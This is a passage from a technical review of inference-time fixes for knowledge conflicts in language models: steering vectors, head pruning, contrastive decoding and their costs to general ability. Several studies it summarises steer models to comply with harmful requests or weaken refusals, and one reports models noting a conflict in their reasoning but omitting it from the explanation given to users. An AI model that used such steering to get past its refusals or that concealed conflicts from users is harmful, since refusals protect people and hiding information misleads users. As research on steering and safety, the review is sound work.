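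A shared direction also did well in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies conflicts between answers from different times in a model's own memory. One vector averaged over all the conflicts worked about as well as separate vectors for each subject area or each type of fact. The specialised vectors did better in an early trial on one model, but that advantage disappeared on a held-out test set.

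### Inputs that move the wrong way

Premise 3 is about single inputs, and a vector's average effect can differ from its effect on any one of them. Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that CAA vectors move the model away from the intended behaviour on many inputs, and that some behaviours are hard to steer at any layer or strength.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. They built CAA vectors for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, and measured how each vector changed the gap between the two answers' logits in Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors worked on average, but the gap moved the wrong way on about a third of the inputs, with a range of 3% to 50% across question sets. A shift in the gap doesn't always change the answer,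 so these figures overstate how often steering made the answer worse.

One study compared seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, with and without instructions or examples. None was clearly better, even though vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The choice of behaviour mattered more. Steering worked best where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions and the positive and negative activations formed separate clusters. For example, suppose the first coordinate is the source value. The differences (5, −2) and (5, 4) agree on it, so their average, (5, 1), keeps it. The differences (5, −2) and (−4, 3) average to (0.5, 0.5), which is short and resembles neither.

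Bas and Novak seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the distance between the average positive and average negative activations had almost no correlation with steering success (−0.045). But that distance is uninformative if the clusters around the averages are wide enough to overlap. Braun and colleagues took this spread into account, so the two results are probably compatible.

How well steering worked in the 50-behaviour study depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the intended trait. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, 71.3 on undesirable tendencies such as deception, 67.1 on stock characters such as pirates and 51.4 on public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge. However, the same model scored 89.1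 on public figures when the prompt told it whom to play, so it had the knowledge, and a vector built from 200 short examples failed to bring it out.

### Removing the unstable part of a vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute the unreliability to a small part of each vector. They use a loss that measures how far the model is from the intended behaviour, such as the negative log-probability of "Great" as the first word of a cheerful reply. The steering Hessian, the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a few sharp directions, a tiny change to the vector changes behaviour a lot, but the size and sign of the effect vary between inputs. Changes in flat directions have small but consistent effects.

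CAA takes no account of this difference, so Azizi and colleagues correct the vector afterwards.

1. Build a CAA vector v from 20 contrast pairs.
2. Use 12 other prompts to estimate the 15 sharpest directions, e₁ to e₁₅, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor.
3. Subtract the part of v that lies along them: v_clean = v − Σ (eᵢ·v)eᵢ.

In the two-dimensional example, if the country value were the sharp direction, the vector (5, 1) would become (5, 0). This would remove 1/26, or about 4%, of the squared length, and the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In real models, the removed part was 1–5%.

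The tests covered sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusal of harmful requests in versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights. The corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on generated text. At one layer of Mistral, for example, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Qwen, the original refusal vector backfired, cutting refusals from 78% to between 36% and 44%, whereas the corrected vector raised them to between 88% and 98%. In all four refusal tests where the original backfired, the corrected vector also beat the original with its sign reversed, by 23 to 38 points. On flattery, the correction mostly limited the damage that CAA did to the model's honesty.

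The correction looks useful, but the explanation for it is less certain. Azizi and colleagues also steered with only the sharp part of each vector and found that it failed on 53–100% of inputs across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Random vectors failed on 60–86% of inputs in most of the same conditions. They counted an input as a failure whenever an unwanted opening word was more probable than the wanted one, which may often be true without steering. The sharp part also accounted for nearly all of CAA's effect on Llama's output probabilities, so the corrected vector may do better partly because it disturbs the model less. None of the four behaviours involves a conflict between memory and context, so these results don't show whether the correction would help Lou and colleagues' vectors.

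### Function vectors and task vectors

Some vectors are meant to bring out a skill instead of an attitude. When a prompt contains several worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, a model usually continues the pattern. Function vectors and task vectors are designed to capture the pattern so that the model can follow it without the examples. To build a function vector, an experimenter averages each selected attention head's output over many such prompts and sums the averages. The experimenter then adds this vector to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer of a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream at the same layer in the new prompt.

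Da Silva and colleagues, who also re-tested DoLa, tried these vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they compared the model's accuracy with a vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

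| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The tuned row is generous because it reports the best result over many combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. Even so, nearly half the pairings fell short of 90% of the model's own accuracy with five examples. That accuracy shows that the model had the skill, so a shortfall means the vector failed to elicit it. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion weights. Function vectors followed no clear pattern across models and were especially weak for translation out of English.

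Function vectors also rely on the assumption that a few heads carry the task information. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The best layer for adding a vector varied widely between models and tasks, and for some combinations of the two no layer worked. A layer and strength chosen for one model are therefore a poor guide for another, and anyone who changes models needs labelled examples to find new ones.

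## What the fixes cost in general ability

Pruning a head or adding a fixed vector changes what the model does on every input, including the many inputs that contain no conflict. Premise 5 requires the model's other abilities to survive this. The capability cost can take four forms:

- wrong answers on clean prompts that the unmodified model gets right
- losses in unrelated skills, such as arithmetic
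- worse text, which may repeat itself, miss the point or never end
- extra computation

Few experiments cover all four methods. For DoLa, Chuang and colleagues measured the time per token, tested reasoning and school mathematics, and had GPT-4 rate chatbot answers. Rimsky and colleagues checked general capabilities under CAA, and Li, Chen and Tong checked JuICE on clean prompts. Jin and colleagues warned that the heads they pruned in PH3 may serve other functions, such as linking distant parts of a text, and wrote that the effect on the model's original capabilities "remains unexplored". The later JuICE experiments were the first to show PH3's 17-point loss on clean prompts in Gemma 2B.

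### Extra computation

Applying a steering vector takes almost no computation. In a model with 8 billion weights, it takes about 4,096 additions per token at one layer, compared with roughly 8 billion multiplications to run the model itself. Scaling or pruning a head takes similarly little. DoLa also has to pass the outputs of several early layers through the output matrix, which raised the time per token from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds in LLaMA-7B and from 321.6 to 324.9 in LLaMA-65B. The increase was between 1% and 8% in all four model sizes.

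CAD and JuICE both run the model twice, but CAD's second run processes fewer tokens because it omits the document. Suppose a prompt has a document of 1,000 tokens and a question of 50, and the answer takes 10 tokens. Ordinary decoding processes 1,060 tokens, and CAD's second run adds only 60, or 6%. With an answer of 1,000 tokens, the second run adds 1,050 tokens to 2,050, or 51%. JuICE has to repeat the whole prompt, so it doubles the count in both cases. The 1.18 times that Lee and colleagues counted for CAD therefore depends on the length of their documents and answers as well as on the method. Token counts also understate the delay for long answers, because a model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time.

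### Harm on clean prompts

CAD's large losses on ordinary questions are the clearest case of harm where nothing needed fixing, but steering can cause the same kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues took questions with no knowledge conflict that three models already answered correctly from the passage, so the unsteered scores were 99–100%. When they steered the models towards the context, SpARE lowered the scores to 77–95%, depending on the model and test set. Their own method, which changes far fewer features, kept them at 95–99%. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap, where SpARE scored 76.8% and their method scored 99.2%.

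This is a fairly mild check, because steering towards a correct passage pushes the model in the direction it was already taking. Questions without a passage would be a harder test, since the model has to answer them from memory, which the intervention weakens.

An intervention that weakens a model's memory to fix a conflict may well hurt its performance on questions that depend on that memory. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to reason from the form of an argument and disregard its content. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the models' performance dropped more in factual subjects than in reasoning subjects, which the paper attributes to the inhibition of factual memory.

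### Steering under a loss budget

The most careful measurement of damage to unrelated skills is for CAA, in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). Raj steered instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on seven behaviours: agreeing with the user, refusing requests, making up facts, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Raj set a limit in advance on how much skill the model could lose, then looked for the strongest steering within that limit.

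1. Build a CAA vector for each behaviour at every layer, from questions with two opposite answers, and rescale the vectors in a layer to the same length.
2. On a separate set of questions, find the layer where steering in both directions changes the model's answers most.
3. At that layer, try four positive and four negative steering coefficients, up to c = 2 and c = −2. Measure accuracy on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a scene.
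4. For each test, take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Reject the coefficient if the worst of the three values is a loss larger than the budget, which is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
5. Of the remaining coefficients, keep the one that changes the behaviour most. If none remains, keep c = 0, which means no steering.
6. Freeze the layer and the coefficient, then measure behaviour and accuracy again on new questions.

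Each budget has 56 settings, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions. A setting passes the last step if it still changes the behaviour and the pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within the budget on all three tests.

| Loss budget | Settings with some steering | Survived on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
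| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the non-zero settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The settings that failed mostly did so by exceeding the loss budget. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

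Part of this failure rate is statistical. Suppose a vector changes the model's answers to 6% of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change is more than 1 point below zero, so the vector fails the strictest budget. Raj concedes that the results at 1 point may reflect such wide intervals as well as real damage. The coefficients also passed the first check partly by luck, so we should expect some to fail a second.

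MMLU was often the limiting test for Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag was often the limiting test for the other three models. Checking only MMLU would have missed some coefficients that harmed commonsense reasoning. The models also differed in how much steering they tolerated. When a drop of up to 3 points was allowed, 12 of 14 settings were acceptable in Qwen and 8 of 14 in Mistral.

### Losses outside the budget

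A setting that meets the budget has passed three multiple-choice tests. Raj then measured two abilities that were not used to select the settings. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Each model attempted only 64 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by about 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 settings. The average is more reliable than the individual results, although all the settings were tested on the same 64 problems.

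The other test measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts each next token, on Wikipedia text. Steering raised it by 6.63% on average, so the models gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. Perplexity rose more when the vector was longer relative to the residual stream, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

Longer outputs may explain why mathematics suffered more than the protected tests, though this has not been tested. A multiple-choice question needs one decision, whereas a worked solution needs many correct steps, and the vector acts on every token. If steering adds a 1% chance of error to each of ten steps, nearly 10% of solutions that would have been right go wrong.

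Without a budget, the losses can be much larger. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a method that automatically chooses which features to steer. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-weight Llama and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-weight one. The result comes from one steering method, one benchmark and one model family.

Steering can also change other behaviours. Raj steered each behaviour at seven depths and measured the other six, which gave 1,176 combinations. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to shift each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. Similarity was almost uncorrelated with the size of the shift (0.04). In a larger study of 67 behaviours in three models, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. Often, steering towards one behaviour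 strengthened a second, but steering towards the second weakened the first. Comparing vectors is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the steered model.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods in two sizes of Gemma 2 and averaged eleven measures of harm, including language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, fluency and bias. For methods with an adjustable strength, the average harm generally grew with the intended effect. Vectors calculated directly from activations, as in CAA, generally caused more harm for a given effect than interventions trained on the task. Some weak interventions improved a score they were not meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the vector probably carried some unrelated trait along with the intended one.

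Most checks also use only English prompts. The same experiments tested a vector built from the difference between average activations, calculated as in CAA, in Gemma 2 2B on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect was the same as in English, a gain of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the harm roughly doubled. On scales of the same length, the loss in relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, which included prompting and fine-tuning.

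### Worse and unfinished text

Multiple-choice scores give little information about what a model writes, so Raj had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, using the 3-point settings. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
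| Refusing requests | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making up facts | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the first behaviour moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering away from made-up facts produced more of them. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and 24 prompts per behaviour is a small sample. Even so, steering that worked when the model chose between two given answers did not always have the same effect on free text.

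Raj compared replies in sets of three, one for each steering direction and one without steering. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of its 24 replies failed to end when Raj steered it away from refusal, and five of 24 when he steered it towards made-up facts. Raj removed these sets before the judging, so the scores in the table leave out the worst text.

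The usual checks are likely to miss such failures. According to *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), evaluations often use perplexity and MMLU to detect general damage, although several studies have found that perplexity is an unreliable measure of the quality of generated text. For example, a sentence repeated endlessly is very easy to predict, so it can score well. MMLU is multiple choice, so the model never has to finish a paragraph.

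DoLa has a milder form of the problem, especially in long chains of reasoning, and uses a repetition penalty to control it. Its results on generated text therefore reflect the combined effect of the layer contrast and the penalty.

### Pruning heads to suppress memorised text

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruning heads reduced recited training text by 44–94% with little or no loss in language modelling. One might expect pruning to do more damage than adding a small vector, because it removes a head's output entirely, but the pruned heads seemed unnecessary.

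Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave every head a switch and trained the switches while keeping the weights fixed. The training objective rewarded switching heads off and penalised any increase in the model's prediction error on a chosen benchmark. One version used WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the other used LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. They gave the pruned model the opening tokens of a sequence it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next tokens exactly.

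The WikiText version of the procedure removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. The number of sequences that the model continued correctly for 16 tokens fell from 5,590 to 315, and perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads reduced the number further, to 140, but raised perplexity to 146.82. A model that predicts English this badly will also fail to recite memorised text, so a count of memorised sequences means little without a measure of general ability.

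The experiment's weak point is how it measures ability. For each pruned model, the paper reports performance only on the benchmark used to choose the heads, though on new passages. A head that matters for arithmetic or for finding a fact in a long document could look useless on Wikipedia text, and the paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks may miss factual recall and long-context reasoning.

Pruning also seems to have changed the rest of the network. On memorised text, the remaining heads spread their attention much more widely than the full model's heads had, with average entropy rising from about 1.27 to 3.53 in GPT-2 XL and from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia-2.8B. Perplexity on one kind of text isn't enough to tell whether this change harmed other tasks. The result is encouraging for head reweighting, but PH3's effect on general ability remains unexplored. PH3 chooses heads for their effect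 on a conflict, with no penalty for losing other abilities.

### Keeping the activation in a normal range

Several methods try to preserve general ability by limiting how far steering moves the residual stream from its usual values. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes repetitive and less fluent text to steered activations that have drifted from those of natural text in length or direction. To limit this drift, it rescales the steered activation to its original length and keeps its component along the steering vector within a fixed range.

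The two-dimensional example from activation addition shows what each guard can do. The Poland prompt ended at (−2, 4), which has length about 4.5. Adding the steering vector with c = 10 moved it to (48, 14), which has length 50. Later layers' outputs keep their usual size, so they hardly affect an activation eleven times too long. Rescaling brings the activation back to about (4.3, 1.3), where those outputs matter again. But it keeps the direction, so the Poland and France prompts are still only 9° apart. Limiting the component along the steering vector does help separate them, because it prevents the steering from swamping the rest of the activation, but it also limits the steering's effect.

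### Choosing the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the cost as a quantity to minimise. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the activation x fixed and requires the steered activation x′ to have a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector. Many activations meet both conditions. COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

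J = (x′ − x)ᵀ W (x′ − x)

where W is a matrix estimated from the model's activations on reference text. It records how strongly each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together. A change along a direction that the model uses heavily raises J more than the same change along a direction it seldom uses. The method starts from the simplest solution, which rotates x straight towards the steering vector, and moves in small steps to solutions with a lower J. The straight rotation is an existing method called Slerp.

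A small example needs three numbers. Suppose x = (0, 1, 0), the steering vector points along the first number, and the required similarity is 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose also that the first and third numbers tend to rise and fall together in ordinary text, so that a change (d₁, d₂, d₃) has the cost

J = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₁d₃

Slerp changes x by (0.6, −0.2, 0), which gives a disturbance of 0.40. COAST moves x to (0.6, 0.77, −0.23), which gives a disturbance of 0.33. Lowering the third number partly offsets the disturbance to features that depend on both the first and the third, and the activation still moves as far towards the steering vector as it does with Slerp.

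Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by steering four instruction-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and measured general ability on six tests of 100 questions each. On Gemma 2 9B, ActAdd made the model comply with 30–40% of requests but lowered its test performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering, the rotation method of Vu and Nguyen, preserved performance, but the model complied with fewer than 10% of requests. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than ActAdd at the same level of compliance.

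Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the length fixed, which Slerp also does. The table shows averages over a range of steering strengths, first for Slerp and then for COAST.

| Model | Compliance, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 → 54.76 | 60.10 → 60.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 → 52.13 | 65.95 → 65.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 → 19.48 | 71.88 → 72.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.64 → 6.93 | 71.41 → 71.39 |

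The differences in accuracy are at most a third of a point, and the largest gain in compliance is two points. In Qwen, both methods preserved accuracy but had very little effect on behaviour, and COAST had slightly less effect than Slerp. A method that hardly changes behaviour will do little damage, so a small loss of accuracy is informative only relative to the size of the effect. The extra steps slowed the models by 0.9–4.0% compared with no steering.

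Nguyen and colleagues also propose J as a warning sign of lost ability. In Qwen, higher J went with lower accuracy on all six tests, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the comparison combined two methods at many strengths, and stronger steering both raises J and lowers accuracy. The correlations therefore don't show that J would correctly rank two interventions with the same effect.

### Steering only where it is needed

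Another way to limit the loss of general ability is to steer only the tokens that need correcting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods that steer Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion. One of them, StTP, changes a token's activation only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary between, for example, honest and dishonest text. This largely preserved the model's abilities when steering towards compassion. When steering towards honesty, many neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side, so StTP steered inputs that needed no correction, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. Another variant, StMP, stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model at every strength tested.

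The same difficulty applies to any method designed to intervene only during a knowledge conflict. How much it harms performance on clean prompts depends on how often it misclassifies them as conflicts, so researchers have to test the boundary between the two on ordinary text as well as on the examples used to define it.

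## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A user can prompt a model to rely on a document or ignore it, and a developer can train the model to choose between the two. An internal intervention at inference time has to work better than both prompting and training to justify the resulting loss of capability.

Internal fixes need no training, are reversible, and let the user set their strength separately for each request. They may also work when a model ignores instructions in the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues give good evidence of this. Every prompt in their tests told the model to use only the references supplied, yet with greedy decoding four base models followed the altered passages of NQ-Swap only 36–47% of the time. Their dynamic contrast raised this to 54–66%. However, these models had no instruction tuning, so they were unlikely to follow the prompt anyway. Internal fixes also combine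 well with prompting. PH3 together with a prompt beat either one alone on every conflict set that Jin and colleagues tested.

### AxBench

The broadest comparison of steering with its rivals comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tested whether each method could make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features and had GPT-4o mini write training examples, 144 per concept. An AI judge then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

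score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the bridge scores 0, and one that mentions it awkwardly (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. The table averages results over the two layers they tested in each model.

| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
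|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Computes a vector as CAA does | 0.24 | 0.24 |
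| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of one labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting scores much higher on the larger model, while the steering vectors score no higher. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, though. ReFT-r1 and the difference of averages both add one direction to the residual stream, but training the direction, as ReFT-r1 does, more than doubles the score.

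The ranking is quite different for detecting whether a text contains the concept. The difference of averages scored 0.94, prompting 0.93 and the sparse autoencoders 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at making the model produce it.

Part of the autoencoders' failure comes from their labels, as Wu and colleagues suspected. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them with the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting, which also improved because the new labels were simpler. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the comparison left out concepts without a good feature. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider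 it more useful for research than for production.

AxBench tests whether a method can add a topic to a reply. This is closer to making certain words more likely than to strengthening one of two competing answers, so a vector that adds topics poorly might still be good at selecting which source the model relies on.

### The same comparison on knowledge conflicts

In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning, PH3, COIECD and other methods on knowledge conflicts, using 11 models and tuning each method on separate validation questions. For prompting, they wrote or generated 12 wordings per dataset and chose among them for each model. The table shows how often three of the models gave the passage's answer when it contradicted their memory. The COUNTERFACT questions here are one-sentence facts, 80% about capitals. For Natural Questions, they replaced the answer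 in each passage, as in NQ-Swap.

| Test and model | Unchanged | Prompt | Fine-tuning | PH3 | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT, Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 | 99.6 | 65.1 | 89.7 | 66.0 |
| COUNTERFACT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 97.8 | 47.4 | 96.3 | 36.0 |
| COUNTERFACT, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 25.9 | 98.6 | 62.3 | 84.0 | 9.1 |
| Natural Questions, Pythia 6.9B | 43.9 | 43.9 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6 | 66.5 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
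| Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 65.0 | 66.7 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 60.1 |

A better prompt helped more than any internal fix on the one-sentence facts, but nothing helped much on the realistic passages. Hagström and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Their default COUNTERFACT prompt, which followed earlier work, had no instruction or worked examples, while their default Natural Questions prompt had both, so they ask whether some methods merely make up for a poor prompt. The same question applies to much of the research on attention heads, which also uses bare sentence completion.

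The benchmark also includes irrelevant contexts. For example, a prompt might state that a Japanese comic was created in Denmark and then ask where the White Stripes formed, which the model should answer from memory. The unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B kept its remembered answer in 79.0% of such cases, compared with 81.3% with prompting and only 16.7% with PH3. In the instruction-tuned version, however, prompting cut the figure from 84.5% to 35.3%, below PH3's 54.1%. No method did well on correct, conflicting and irrelevant contexts together, and on the realistic datasets the average gain over the unmodified models was close to zero.

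Hagström and colleagues also tried asking a model in a separate step whether the context was relevant. This worked very well for irrelevant contexts but badly for false ones. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct recognised a false one-sentence fact as relevant only 11% of the time, because models tended to label statements irrelevant when they contradicted what the models had learned in training.

### Training a model to use its context

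*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction tuning at first makes a model rely more on the context the user supplies, then less. As Llama 2 7B was tuned on TULU, a general collection of instructions and answers, the share of replies that followed a counterfactual context rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in Pythia and Mistral models and with two other training sets. A prompt telling the model to prefer the context did not prevent the decline.

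They traced the fall to training examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. A model can name Lionel Messi's country without reading the biography in the prompt, but it cannot add up the price of a trip without the itinerary. In training, the push from each example is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 0.1 for examples that need the context and 0.8 for those that repeat a known fact. The first kind pushes attention towards the context with a strength of 0.9, and the second pushes it towards the subject of the question, and so towards memory, with a strength of 0.2. Once the model has learned to copy, p might be 0.95 and 0.85. The pushes are then 0.05 and 0.15, so the push towards memory is now the stronger one.

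Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal happens in a network with one layer and one head. They tested the explanation in Llama 2 7B by removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context, and the fall almost disappeared.

Adding false contexts to the training data transfers about as poorly as some of the internal fixes. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, another instruction-tuning dataset, the model followed counterfactual biographies more often but did no better on proverbs with a changed ending. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with correct passages, fell from 76% to 62%. Similarly, *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on the context made it more faithful to the context but cut its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

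Training a model both to follow and to doubt its context can work better. The fine-tuning method in CUB trains on a mix of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. On Natural Questions, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 71.7% to 76.7% with correct passages, from 65.6% to 68.8% with altered ones and from 25.3% to 41.7% with irrelevant ones. Its average across the three, 62.4%, is slightly higher than that of the unmodified 32B model. But in the instruction-tuned 7B model, the same training lowered the score with correct passages from 76.2% to 59.6%. On a fact-checking task, it also reduced the share of answers that agreed with evidence contradicting the model's memory from 57.1% to 13.2%. PH3 left that share nearly unchanged, at 54.7%.

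*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on three kinds of example: a question alone, a question with a helpful passage, and a question with a misleading passage, where the target is the model's own answer. The trained model has no explicit switch, so the user can't adjust how much it relies on a passage. Wang et al. (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning*, provide a switch by adding a special indicator to the training examples that depend on their context. In three models, this restored much of the use of context lost in instruction fine-tuning, without harming general instruction following.

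Minder's experiments come closest to a direct comparison. The fine-tuned model chose the right source more often with a written instruction than with the steering direction.

### What current models do when asked

These comparisons mostly involve open models with at most 32 billion weights. How much an internal fix could add to a large model depends on how well that model already responds to its context and to instructions about that context.

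Without an instruction, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, followed one-sentence falsehoods in CUB 25.7% of the time and gave the true answer 72.7% of the time. With the tuned prompt, it followed them 95.6% of the time and still answered from memory 94.0% of the time when the context was irrelevant. On Natural Questions, it gave the passage's answer 84.2% of the time when the passage was correct and 54.2% when it was altered. The tuned prompt lowered both figures by four to five points, so there was still some room for improvement on realistic passages.

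Newer models follow documents more readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* told each model in a single message what it had "previously stated", then showed it a document that contradicted this. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, Gemini 97.1% and Claude 94.2%. In a version spread over several turns, the figures were 84.0%, 96.0% and 85.1%. Strengthening the context could therefore raise these rates by at most 2 to 6 points in the first design and 4 to 16 in the second. A prompt that asked Gemini to use its own knowledge cut its rate of following the document to 11.8%. Wording alone thus changed the rate by about 85 points, more than the 68 points that Lou and colleagues' steering vector achieved in its best transfer test on Llama 3.1 8B. The two tests differ, but neither suggests that a large model needs a vector to switch between a document and its own knowledge.

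A model that ignores a document can still answer incorrectly. Without a document, Gemini answered only 46.2% of these questions correctly, so for many of them it had no correct answer in memory.

False documents are harder to handle when nobody has labelled them as false. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini and two open models did, which matches the order in the multi-turn results above. The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and the open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Documents about psychology misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. A vector that strengthened memory could reverse some of these errors, but anyone who knew which documents were false could tell the model so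 in the prompt.

### Who can use each method

The methods also differ in the access they require.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text in and text out | Comparing wordings |
| Context-aware decoding and its adaptive variants | Full next-token probabilities, with and without the context | Choosing a strength, or training a conflict classifier |
| DoLa | The residual stream at several layers and the output matrix | Choosing a range of layers |
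| Head reweighting | The output of each attention head, with the means to change it | Labelled prompts for finding the heads |
| Activation addition | The residual stream, with the means to change it | Contrasting prompts, a layer and a coefficient |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a training service from the provider | Training examples and much more computation |

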